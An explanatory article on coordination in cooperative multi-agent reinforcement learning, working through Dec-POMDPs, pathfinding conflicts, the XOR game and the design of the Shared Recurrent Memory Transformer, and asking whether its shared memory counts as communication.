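# Shared memory as a means of coordination in transformer-based multi-agent reinforcement learning

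## Coordinating agents that each see only part of the world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, traffic signals or units in a computer game. In cooperative settings, they work toward a common result. A good action for one agent usually depends on what the others are doing, but each agent sees only its own surroundings, a limitation called partial observability.

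Agents can make up for what they cannot see by sending one another messages, following a fixed rule, or writing to a common memory that the whole team reads. Sagirova, Kuratov and Burtsev (2025) built such a memory into a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They called the model the Shared Recurrent Memory Transformer (SRMT).

Two agents in separate rooms, joined by a corridor one cell wide, illustrate most of the coordination problem. Each agent's goal is in the other's room. They block each other if both enter the corridor, and neither reaches its goal if both wait. One must wait while the other crosses, but no one tells them which should go first.

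### The decision problem in formal terms

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from a set of agents and a set of states. A state is the full situation, which in the corridor example means the map, both positions and both goals. At each time step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, such as moving to a neighbouring cell or waiting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, a reward function scores the joint action, and an observation function determines what each agent then sees, $o_i$. A horizon limits the number of steps, or a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

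Since no agent sees the state, each has to rely on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is the product

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The product matters a great deal in what follows. Given their histories, the agents draw their actions independently of one another.

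Agents keep a history because different situations can produce the same current observation. For example, if each agent sees a window of five by five cells centred on itself, it sees only two cells ahead. An agent at the mouth of the corridor that sees two empty cells can't tell from this observation whether the other agent has left or only backed up to the third cell. Only what came before can distinguish the two cases. Amato notes that policies using the current observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

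The number of possible histories also makes the problem hard. With two possible observations and a horizon of three steps, an agent can face 7 histories. With two actions, that gives $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies per agent, or 16,384 pairs for a team of two. At five steps, each agent has 31 histories and over two billion policies. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, so in practice the computation grows roughly doubly exponentially. The fully observable single-agent problem can be solved in polynomial time.

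Amato's Dec-POMDP has a single reward for the whole team. Sagirova and colleagues use the same name for a model that gives each agent its own reward. Strictly, their model is a partially observable stochastic game, a more general model that reduces to a Dec-POMDP when all agents have the same reward.

### Pathfinding and its two kinds of conflict

The corridor is an instance of multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF). The map is a graph with a vertex for each cell and an edge between neighbouring cells. Each agent has a start and a goal, and at every step it moves along an edge or waits. In the one-shot version, the task ends when the agents have reached their goals; in the lifelong version, each agent receives a new goal whenever it reaches one. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a collision as two agents simultaneously occupying the same vertex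 or crossing the same edge in opposite directions.

The position of agent $i$ after $x$ steps is $\pi_i[x]$. (Pathfinding papers use $\pi$ for a path, not a policy.) A vertex conflict is then $\pi_i[x] = \pi_j[x]$, and a head-on exchange is $\pi_i[x+1] = \pi_j[x]$ together with $\pi_j[x+1] = \pi_i[x]$. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) calls the exchange a swapping conflict and uses "edge conflict" only for two agents crossing an edge in the same direction, while *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) uses "edge conflict" for both. The difference matters little, because agents that cross an edge together in the same direction already share a cell. An edge rule therefore adds only a ban on swapping to the vertex rule.

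Both conflicts can occur when two agents enter the corridor from opposite ends at the same moment. If the corridor has three cells, both try to step into the middle one, which is a vertex conflict. If it has four, they meet in the second and third cells and would next have to swap cells. In the simulations of Sagirova and colleagues, agents about to collide stay where they are, so they remain stuck until one backs out.

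### Going or waiting

Now reduce the corridor to one simultaneous choice. Each agent goes or waits, and the team succeeds only if the choices differ. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this as the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose the agents are identical, have seen the same things and share no signal. Each then goes with the same probability $p$. The first goes and the second waits with probability $p(1-p)$, the reverse case has the same probability, and so the team succeeds with probability

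$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The square cannot be negative, so the agents' success rate never exceeds one half, and they reach one half only when $p = 0.5$. The rate falls as $p$ moves away from that value: at $p = 0.9$ they succeed 18 per cent of the time, and at $p = 1$ they never succeed.

Identical agents are common in practice. Most cooperative systems use parameter sharing, meaning that every agent runs a copy of one network, because pooled experience makes learning faster. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports a higher median win rate for a shared network than for separate ones in all ten StarCraft combat scenarios it compares, including one where the rates were 89.1 and 44.4 per cent.

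One agent cannot fix this alone. If its partner goes or waits with equal probability, going and waiting both succeed half the time. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons et al., 2022) analyzes the same structure with two identical taxis and two groups of passengers. It proves that when identical players share a strategy that is locally optimal among shared strategies, no single player gains by departing from it. Both agents have to change. If one goes with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ and the other with $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, the probability of success rises to $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon^2$. Any small difference between the agents is therefore worth enlarging, provided they move in opposite directions.

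Larger teams do worse. If $n$ agents must take $n$ different lanes and each chooses at random, they all succeed with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 0.22 for three agents and under 0.04 for five. The real corridor is easier than the game in one respect, since agents can try again. Two agents choosing at random need two attempts on average, so a failed attempt only delays them.

A wider view helps agents coordinate only if it reveals a difference between them. If two agents are in mirrored positions, each sees itself at one end and its partner at the other, even with the whole map in view, so a shared network gives both the same answer. If one agent is one cell from the corridor and the other is four cells away, and both can see both distances, they can follow the rule that the nearer one goes. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*,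 tested networks with and without a tie-breaking mechanism. The two did about equally well when agents gathered food that appeared at random places, because the scattered food already distinguished the agents. On the XOR game, the network without the mechanism scored 0 when each agent took its most likely action and 0.5 when each drew its action at random.

A convention, such as numbering the agents and letting number 1 go first, breaks the tie directly. Fu and colleagues tried this in Bridge, a grid game with a one-lane crossing in which agents are penalized for every step spent away from their goals. A shared policy scored −0.64, while the same network with the agent's number as an extra input scored −0.48, the best possible. This works only if both agents follow the same convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that pairs from separate training runs may break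 the same tie in different ways, so an agent that learned "left goes first" can fail beside one that learned "right goes first". Conventions also become outdated when the correct choice changes. In *Position*, Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fixed numbers solve the static game, then make the correct lane assignment depend on a hidden variable that changes every 25 steps. No agent sees the variable, so no fixed rule can follow it.

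Remembering the last attempt helps once the two agents have acted differently. If both went or both waited, their histories are still identical and their chance of success on the next attempt is again one half. If one went and the other waited, their histories differ, and a rule such as "do what you did last time" succeeds from then on. Over many crossings, agents without memory fail half the time, while agents with this rule fail once on average before their first success and never after it. "Do the opposite of last time" works just as well, but only if both agents use it. In the two-round game of *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), a player who repeats and a player who switches always fail in the second round if they succeeded in the first.

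One use of shared information is to break ties. Identical agents that see the same coin land heads still act alike, so they need signals that differ, and each needs to know which signal is its own. Patil and colleagues had every agent draw a random number at each step and broadcast it. The agent with the higher number disregards the other, and the agent with the lower number takes the other into account. This raised the score on the XOR game to 1.0. If each agent sends $k$ random bits and a tie counts as failure, two agents succeed with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$. One bit gives 50 per cent, no better than tossing coins in private, and ten bits give 99.9 per cent.

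Agents can also use shared memory to report facts that others cannot see. In a corridor 30 cells long, an agent at one end cannot see that its partner is already halfway through. If the partner has written its position to the shared memory, the agent can read it and wait. The memory can also store a tie-breaker, but the tie-breaker must come from elsewhere, because agents with identical histories and no random draws write identical entries.

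### Attention and recurrent memory

Agents read such a memory through attention, the basic operation of a transformer. A transformer takes a list of vectors, or tokens, and revises them by mixing in information from one another. It multiplies each token by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the keys of the others, decides how much of each value to take:

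$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from one list, such as an agent's own recent observations. In cross-attention the queries come from one list and the keys and values from another.

Agent A is at the mouth of the corridor and reads a memory with two slots, one for each agent. A's query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The key of A's own slot is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the key of B's slot is (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with these keys are 0 and 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0 and 2. The softmax divides $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ by their sum, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. A slot's value is 1 if its writer is inside the corridor and 0 if not. With B inside and A outside, A reads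 $0.12 \times 0 + 0.88 \times 1 = 0.88$, and later layers can turn this high value into a strong preference for waiting. With both agents outside, A reads 0. In a trained network the entries have no assigned meanings like these, and training adjusts the matrices until the mixture is useful. The weights also depend on the size of the team. With ten slots, nine of them scoring 0, B's slot would get a weight of only 0.45.

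Self-attention over past observations covers only those still in the input list. A recurrent memory token can retain information for longer. The network adds one vector to the list, uses attention to mix it with the observations, and carries the updated vector to the next time step. If agent A saw agent B leave the corridor at step 5, that observation may have dropped off the list by step 40, but the memory vector can still hold a trace of it. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) works this way, and in the comparisons by Sagirova and colleagues, each RMT agent keeps its vector private. SRMT adds a cross-attention step that lets every agent read the whole team's vectors.

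### Learning, and what agents know when they act

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Many systems, SRMT among them, use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two parts together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the total reward still to come. The advantage $\hat{A}$ of an action is the amount by which it turned out better than the critic's estimate. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of the action through their ratio $\rho$ and maximises the average of

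$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right).$$

Suppose an agent waited at the corridor with probability 0.5, waiting had a positive advantage, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes the ratio of new to old probability 1.2. Clipping keeps the objective constant above that ratio, which limits how much one lucky episode can change the policy.

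Agents can use different information in training than they use when acting, and Amato sorts methods by this difference. Under central control, one policy maps the histories of all agents to a joint action. This makes the corridor trivial, because a single decision sends one agent and holds the other. The drawback is the number of joint actions, which is about $5 \times 10^{44}$ for 64 agents with five actions each. The Multi-Agent Transformer avoids enumerating them by choosing for one agent at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. But each agent then needs to know what its predecessors chose, so Amato classes the method as central control, although others often describe it differently.

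Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common arrangement. During training, the critic may use the full state or every agent's observations, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. In the corridor, the critic can learn exactly how bad it is for both agents to enter, and this shapes their policies, yet two identical agents with identical histories remain at one half. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that further training cannot give agents a channel they lack when they act. They recommend a central coordinator for systems whose operators already monitor the whole team, such as warehouses, and accept CTDE where agents affect one another only weakly.

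In fully decentralised learning, each agent has only its own history and the reward during both training and execution. It treats the other agents as part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. For example, A does best to wait while B mostly goes, but if B learns to wait in the meantime, what A has learned is out of date. Fully decentralised learning may therefore fail to converge, though Amato notes that even the simplest version can perform well.

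SRMT does not fit neatly into any of these arrangements. Sagirova and colleagues describe its training and execution as decentralised, but its agents share weights, which Amato lists as a form of CTDE. Each agent picks its own action without a controller, but only after reading vectors from the whole team. Both CTDE and decentralised learning, as Amato defines them, give an agent less information than this when it acts.

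## How the Shared Recurrent Memory Transformer works, step by step

SRMT builds on two earlier transformers for long texts. The Memory Transformer (2020) adds a few memory vectors to the list of tokens for the network to use as scratch space. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (2022) splits a long text into segments, reads them in order and passes the memory vectors from each segment to the next. SRMT passes memory vectors from one time step to the next in the same way.

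The other component is a shared memory. Sagirova, Kuratov and Burtsev, in *Communication via Shared Memory Improves Multi-agent Pathfinding*, took the idea from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. The theory holds that independent modules in the brain cooperate by exchanging information through a global workspace. In SRMT, the agents act as the modules. A companion paper, *Shared Recurrent Memory Improves Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, describes the mechanism as "pooling and globally broadcasting individual working memories". Every agent writes one slot at every step, so the memory's size grows with the number of agents, whereas some other workspace models make the modules compete for a few slots.

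### What the agent receives

All agents run the same network. At step $t$, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_{i,t}$, a $3 \times m \times m$ array whose three layers each map the cells around the agent. The first layer shows the walls and the agent's current path, the second shows the other agents, and the third shows their goals. In the corridor tests $m$ is 5, and on the larger maps it is 11.

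The path in the first layer comes from a planner outside the network. For the corridor, Sagirova and colleagues used a simple planner that takes the shortest route to the goal at each step. An agent therefore does not have to discover that it must go through the corridor to reach its goal. Its network mostly has to decide when to follow the route and when to wait or back out.

A spatial encoder $E$ compresses the array into one vector, $z_{i,t} = E(o_{i,t})$. The encoder is a ResNet, a type of network common in image recognition, followed by a small dense network. The vector $z_{i,t}$ has 16 numbers in the corridor model and 512 in the model for larger maps.

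The three layers contain no map coordinates, so an agent can't always tell its position from what it currently sees. In a corridor of 30 cells, an agent sees the same thing in every cell from the 3rd to the 28th, with two corridor cells ahead, two behind and walls on both sides. To know how far it has come, the agent has to keep count in its memory.

### From input to action

The network first builds a list of ten vectors:

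$$X_{i,t} = [\,m_{i,t},\; z_{i,t-8},\; \dots,\; z_{i,t-1},\; z_{i,t}\,].$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the agent's own memory vector, the next eight entries are its encoded observations from the past eight steps, and the last is the current one. Self-attention then lets each entry draw on the others:

$$Y_{i,t} = X_{i,t} + \text{SelfAttn}(X_{i,t}).$$

Ten vectors go in and ten come out. The vector for the current observation may now also reflect that the partner was two cells away three steps ago, or whatever the agent noted in its memory long before that. The network adds the result of self-attention to $X_{i,t}$ because it uses the standard block of GPT-2, an earlier language model, which adds the output of each operation to its input. (The block also rescales the vectors before each operation. The equations here leave that out.)

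Up to this point, the agent has used only its own information. Now it reads the shared memory, a list with one vector from each of the $n$ agents:

$$M_t = [\,m_{1,t},\; m_{2,t},\; \dots,\; m_{n,t}\,].$$

It does so by cross-attention, with queries from its own ten vectors and keys and values from the slots:

$$C_{i,t} = Y_{i,t} + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(Y_{i,t}W_Q)(M_tW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)M_tW_V.$$

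$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the learned query, key and value matrices. The softmax gives each of the ten vectors its own weights over the slots, so the vector for the current observation can attend to one teammate while the vector for the memory attends to another. The fraction contains only scores, and the values come only from the slots. If the block did not add $Y_{i,t}$ back in, it would therefore lose the agent's own view of the corridor, except for its effect on the weights.

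Attention runs in several parallel heads, each with its own matrices. The corridor model splits its 16 numbers among four heads, so $d_k = 4$, the length of the query in the earlier worked example. Each head computes ten weights over the slots for each agent, which makes 20 weights for two agents and 640 for 64. The number of self-attention weights stays at 100 regardless of team size.

A feed-forward layer $F$, a small network that treats each vector separately, then completes the block:

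$$H_{i,t} = C_{i,t} + F(C_{i,t}).$$

Finally, three output layers, or heads in another sense of the word, use the result:

$$\pi_i(\cdot) = \text{softmax}(f_{\text{act}}(H_{i,t})), \qquad v_{i,t} = f_{\text{val}}(H_{i,t}), \qquad m_{i,t+1} = f_{\text{mem}}(H_{i,t}).$$

The action head $f_{\text{act}}$ assigns probabilities to waiting and to stepping into each neighbouring cell. The value head $f_{\text{val}}$ is the critic, which the agent needs only during training. The memory head $f_{\text{mem}}$ writes the agent's next memory vector, which replaces the old one in the agent's slot. The other agents read this same vector, so there is no separate message.

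### What each agent can know, and when

The subscript in $m_{i,t+1}$ sets the timing. The memory that agents read at step $t$ came out of the memory head at step $t-1$, when its writer had seen nothing later than $o_{i,t-1}$. So each agent acts on its own observations up to the present and, at best, on everyone else's up to the step before. In the notation of the Dec-POMDP,

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \cdot) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,1:t},\, M_{1:t}),$$

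where $1{:}t$ means "from step 1 to step $t$". The joint policy is still a product, so two SRMT agents with identical inputs can't beat one half in a single round of the XOR game.

Some transformer policies have no such delay. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with policies in which attention runs over all agents' current observations. The agents also sample their actions separately, but each agent's action probabilities depend on what the whole team sees at that moment. Every agent therefore needs the others' current observations before it can act, whereas an SRMT agent needs only the vectors that the others computed one step earlier.

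In this example, a corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. Agent A stands just outside the left end, at position 0, and agent B just outside the right end, at position 11. Each sees two cells ahead, so neither sees the other. The slots start blank, A keeps moving, and B waits for the first two steps. The table shows the most each agent could learn from the other's slot.

| Step | A is at | B is at | B can read about A | A can read about B |
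|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | A was at the left end at step 1, and how likely it was to enter | B was at the right end at step 1, and how likely it was to enter |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | A was in cell 1 at step 2 | B was still outside at step 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | A was in cell 2 at step 3 | B was still outside at step 3, and how likely it was to wait after learning that A had entered |

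At step 2, B can read how likely A was to enter but not whether it did. The action head and the memory head both work from $H_{i,t}$, so the slot can record that A had, say, a 60 per cent chance of entering. The network samples the move from these probabilities, and the memory head does not receive the result. A's observation at step 2 shows it in the corridor, which A writes to memory in the same step and B reads at step 3. The outcome of a choice takes two steps to reach the partner through memory, and the partner's reaction takes one more step to come back.

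That is still much faster than with private memories, where B would first see A at step 10, when A reached cell 9. The gain is larger if both agents enter at step 1. At step 3, when A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 9, each can read from the shared memory that the other is inside, and whichever gives way needs two moves to get back to its end. With private memories, they would notice each other only at step 6, face to face in cells 5 and 6, and the retreat would take five moves.

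The slots don't determine which of the two agents should retreat, since each reads the same kind of information about the other. The agents may be able to decide by direction instead. If the observation is a plain crop of the map, it keeps the map's orientation, so the path in A's first layer runs to the right and the path in B's runs to the left. Mirrored agents get identical inputs only if each window is turned to face the direction of travel. A shared network could therefore learn, without shared memory, that agents heading left back out. But B can't tell from direction alone whether A is about to enter, far away or already halfway through. If B knew that A was still far off, it could cross first and avoid the whole wait.

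The list $X_{i,t}$ contains past observations but not past readings of the slots, so B keeps an old reading only if it copies that reading into its own memory vector. Otherwise, B depends on A to keep writing the same thing. A also relies on its memory vector to know what to write. After nine steps in the middle of a long corridor, all nine observations in its list look alike, and its memory vector holds the only record of when it entered. The network has to learn to keep such records during training.

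### Whose slot is whose

If A reads that someone is inside the corridor, it needs to know whether that someone is B or A itself. Sagirova and colleagues describe the shared memory as an "ordered sequence" of the agents' vectors, which suggests that slot 1 always belongs to agent 1. But cross-attention on its own ignores the order of the slots. Let a permutation matrix $P$ shuffle them, so that the keys become $PK$ and the values $PV$. Then

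$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)PV = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)P^\top PV = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Shuffling the keys shuffles the weights in the same way, and $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so the two shuffles cancel. In the earlier example, where A gave a weight of 0.12 to its own slot and 0.88 to B's, A reads 0.88 whichever slot comes first. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Movable Antenna-aided Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless antennas, contains the matching proof for self-attention among agents with shared weights, showing that reordering the agents reorders their outputs in the same way and changes nothing else.

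The order of the tokens affects the network only if something marks it. In the policies that *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* analyses, each agent's token includes a learned vector for its identity and another for its place in the list. If both vectors are tied to the place in the list, moving an agent to another place changes its token and can change its action. *MARL-GPT* (2026), a single model for several multi-agent environments, adds to the features of each observed agent an identity index, a team index that separates allies from enemies, and an encoding of the time step.

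Sagirova and colleagues' description of SRMT mentions no such mark on the slots. Reusing GPT-2's block doesn't add one either, because GPT-2 adds its position vectors before the first block. However, the size of the network suggests that it has a table of position vectors somewhere. The corridor model has about 271,000 weights. The encoder and output layers account for about 5,000 of them, and one GPT-2 block of width 16 for a little over 4,000. A table of 16,384 position vectors with 16 numbers each would have 262,144 weights, almost exactly the remainder. The comparison network without memory is equally large, so the table, if there is one, probably puts the past observations in order. An agent that saw its partner one cell away and also two cells away needs to know which came first to tell whether the partner is approaching. The weight count doesn't show whether the network adds positions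 to the slots too.

With two agents, each can learn to read mostly from its partner's memory, even without marks showing whose memory is in each slot. An agent's own memory vector is both the first entry in its input list and one of the two slots, so the network can learn queries that score low against keys resembling that vector. This fails when the two memories are nearly identical, but then it makes little difference which one the agent reads.

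Larger teams make it harder, because the agent receives a weighted average instead of a list. Suppose A scores its own slot 0 and scores 2 for any slot whose writer is in the corridor. If there is one other agent and it is in the corridor, A reads 0.88. If there are two others and both are in the corridor, the weights are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and A reads 0.94. These readings are so close that A can barely tell one robot in its way from two, though other heads could learn to separate the two cases.

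Since observations contain no coordinates, a robot on a map with 64 agents may also read that a teammate is stuck at a junction without learning which junction. It could look for slots written by teammates that see walls like those around it, but many places in a maze look alike. This problem doesn't arise in the two-agent task, which has only one corridor.

Designers still have a good reason to leave out identities. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, links policies that ignore identity to the ability to transfer to other tasks and to teams of different sizes and types. A learned position vector for slot 65 would keep its random starting values if the network had trained only with 64 agents. Sagirova and colleagues trained SRMT with 64 agents and also ran it with larger teams. That is easier to explain if the slots carry no learned positions, but it does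 not rule them out.

Whether the slots are marked affects how to interpret a comparison with private memory in the corridor. If they are marked, an agent that recognised its own vector in slot 1 would have a number, and the agents could follow the rule "slot 1 goes first". The same kind of rule let numbered agents cross the bridge in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. An advantage for SRMT over RMT could then come partly from the numbering. If the slots are unmarked, any advantage has to come from what the agents write.

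## Whether reading a common memory counts as communication

Communication between agents is either explicit or implicit. Explicit communication uses a channel that exists for that purpose, as when a robot radios "I am in the corridor" to its partner. Communication is implicit when an agent acts, or changes its surroundings, in a way that others observe and interpret, as when a robot backs out of the corridor and its partner takes the retreat as permission to go.

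SRMT's developers have described their agents' use of shared memory both as communication and as an implicit exchange of information. In the 2024 workshop paper, Sagirova and colleagues concluded that agents "exchange information implicitly" and coordinate "without explicit communication protocols". Yet the paper's title includes "Communication via Shared Memory", and the caption of its main diagram refers to "a communication channel" between the agents' memories. The companion paper, *Shared Recurrent Memory Improves Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, also calls the exchange implicit and leaves "communication" out of its title. The abstract of their longer preprint, posted in January 2025, still describes the agents as exchanging information implicitly.

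The mechanism did not change, but the current version of that preprint attributes coordination to "unconstrained communication" instead, and contrasts this with protocols that have "domain or resource constraints". It still uses the word "implicit" in phrases such as "implicit negotiation" and "implicit coordination channel".

### What "implicit" can mean

In the strictest usage, implicit communication has no dedicated channel. Wittner's review of 29 publications, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reserves the term for signals that agents embed in their actions or leave in the environment, as ants do with pheromones. The best argument for this usage is that it separates systems that need a network from systems that don't, since the two have different drawbacks. According to Wittner, implicit signals are often ambiguous, and performance can suffer because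 each action has to both serve the task and carry information. An SRMT agent avoids the second problem because writing to its memory slot doesn't use up a move.

*Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) describes agents that have no predefined protocol and do not learn to communicate through an explicit channel. SRMT meets only the first condition. The 2024 phrase "without explicit communication protocols" is therefore accurate if "protocol" means a message format designed in advance, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the agents get no information from one another beyond what they can see.

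Other authors draw the line by intention. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts definitions from Breazeal and colleagues, under which communication is explicit if the sender aims to share specific information, and implicit if the information is inherent in the sender's behaviour and not deliberately conveyed. By these definitions, SRMT's communication can reasonably be called implicit. An agent's reward depends on its own progress, never on informing a teammate, and the agent needs the memory vector that its partner reads anyway, for instance to count its own steps in a long corridor.

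Intention is hard to establish for a neural network. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* avoids the problem by studying only the "implicit signal" that an agent gives through its physical position. Agents can also signal intentionally without a message channel. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024), they deliberately choose certain actions, called scouting actions, to convey information. The method averaged 24.91 out of 25 points in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. These agents mean to inform but have no message channel, so whether their signalling counts as explicit depends on which of the two the definition requires.

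The loosest usage best supports SRMT's original wording. Pesce and Montana (2019), in *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Memory-Driven Communication*, call communication implicit when information flows between agents through the structure of their networks. One of their examples is CommNet, which averages the agents' hidden states (the intermediate results of their networks) and feeds the average into the next layer. An SRMT slot is similar because it holds the agent's own recurrent state. Unlike a message that nobody reads, this vector would still be useful to its owner without the cross-attention, as it is in RMT.

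However, Pesce and Montana give their own shared memory the opposite label, an "explicit communication protocol". Their agents read what others left in a common store before acting, then update it, and they learn both operations from reward, with no constraint on the content except its size. Each policy is a function of the agent's private observation and the memory's content,

$$\mu_{\theta_i}: \mathcal{O}_i \times \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{A}_i,$$

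where $\mathcal{O}_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s possible observations, $\mathcal{M}$ the memory, $\mathcal{A}_i$ the agent's possible actions and $\theta_i$ its network weights. An SRMT policy has the same two inputs, with a stretch of past observations added. The main difference is that Pesce and Montana's agents write in order to leave a message, while SRMT's memory head also serves the writer. That difference concerns what the vector is for, and has no bearing on whether information reaches the other agents.

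*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of language models, formally defines an explicit-communication protocol. A system qualifies if it has a stream of public items $y^0, y^1, \dots$, drawn from a finite set, and each agent acts only on that stream up to the previous step and on its own observations, actions and rewards so far. No agent may learn more about another's private history than the stream reveals. SRMT fits if $y^{t-1}$ stands for the slots that agents write at step $t-1$ and read at step $t$. The slots also meet the finite-set requirement, because 64 slots of 512 numbers at 32 bits each take up 1,048,576 bits, which have finitely many possible states.

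The definition is too broad to settle the matter, though, because it allows the stream to be constant and so covers systems in which the agents exchange nothing. RMT, whose memories are private, therefore meets the definition as well.

### A test for a channel

What separates SRMT from RMT is whether one agent's policy depends on other agents' private histories by a route other than the environment. To check, keep everything agent $i$ has observed the same and change only what another agent $j$ has observed. There is a channel if agent $i$'s action probabilities can change:

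$$\pi_i(a \mid o_{i,1:t}, M_{1:t}) \neq \pi_i(a \mid o_{i,1:t}, M'_{1:t}),$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the shared memories that follow from the two histories of agent $j$.

Suppose agent A stands at the mouth of a corridor 30 cells long and sees two empty cells. Agent B is in the 15th cell and coming towards A in one episode, and still in its room in another. If A's observations have been identical in both episodes, then under RMT it enters with the same probability in each. Under SRMT, A reads a different vector from B in each episode, so it can enter with probability 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. SRMT agents can therefore communicate through the shared memory.

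The same test sorts the other arrangements in which agents have something in common.

| Arrangement | How B's private history can affect A's choice | Channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Private memories (RMT) | Only through what A sees of the world | No |
| Shared weights | Not during an episode, because the weights stay fixed | No |
| A critic that sees everything in training | Only through the weights, which stay fixed when the agents act | No |
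| A coin toss that both agents see | Not at all, because the coin carries nobody's history | No |
| Marks that B leaves on the floor | A has to see the mark | No |
| Random numbers that agents broadcast | A receives a number that only B drew | Yes |
| Averaged hidden states (CommNet) | B's hidden state is part of the average that A receives | Yes |
| Shared memory (SRMT) | A reads B's slot | Yes |

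One objection is that the shared memory could be part of the environment, so that reading it would be observation. This is formally possible, since Xie and colleagues prove that any protocol meeting their definition can be rewritten as a game with a larger state, in which the agents' trajectories and returns stay the same. But the same rewriting would make a telephone part of the environment, and then no communication would ever count as explicit.

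It is more useful to define the environment as whatever determines which moves are possible and what rewards they earn. By this definition, the memory slots are not part of the environment, because deleting them would leave the corridor, the legal moves and the rewards unchanged. A slot affects the task only through the agents that read it, whereas a robot standing in the corridor blocks the way even if no other robot observes it. Marks on the floor are a borderline case because they too affect the task only through the robots that notice them. In practice, though, a robot can read a mark in front of it without a network connection.

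The test shows what the architecture allows, but a trained network could still ignore the slots, for example by learning value matrices that turn their contents into zeros. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular team communicates. In the T-maze, for example, SRMT agents usually found the correct branch even though only a teammate had the hint.

The classification also affects how to interpret comparisons between SRMT and other methods. QPLEX, one of the baselines, uses information from the whole team in training, but its agents act independently afterwards. If SRMT outperforms it, part of the gain may come from information that QPLEX's agents never receive. RMT is a better comparison because it differs from SRMT only in that its agents don't share memory.

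### What the agents send

The volume of information can be worked out from the network's dimensions. An agent's memory vector goes into the same list as its encoded observations, and self-attention needs every entry in that list to have the same width. Without an extra layer to resize it, which Sagirova and colleagues do not describe, the vector has 512 numbers in the model for large maps and 16 in the corridor model. At 32-bit precision, 512 numbers take up 2,048 bytes. With 64 agents, each one needs the vectors of 63 others:

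$$63 \times 512 \times 4 = 129{,}024 \text{ bytes per step, or about 129 kB.}$$

With 1,024 agents, the largest team tested for speed, the figure is about 2.1 MB. The team's total depends on whether each agent can reach all its teammates with one broadcast or has to send each a separate copy.

| Agents | Numbers per vector | Each agent receives per step | Team sends, with broadcasts | Team sends, with separate copies |
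|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 bytes | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| 64 | 512 | 129 kB | 131 kB | 8.3 MB |
| 1,024 | 512 | 2.1 MB | 2.1 MB | 2.1 GB |

The total amount agents send grows in proportion to the team's size if they broadcast, but roughly with the square of its size if they send separate copies, in which case 16 times as many agents send about 260 times as much.

On the large maps, an observation is a 3 × 11 × 11 array, or 363 numbers, so a memory slot of 512 numbers could in principle hold all of it. If agents copied their observations into their slots at every step, each would have access to everything the others observed, with a delay of one step. In the corridor model, an observation has 75 numbers and a slot has only 16, so each agent has to select or compress what it stores.

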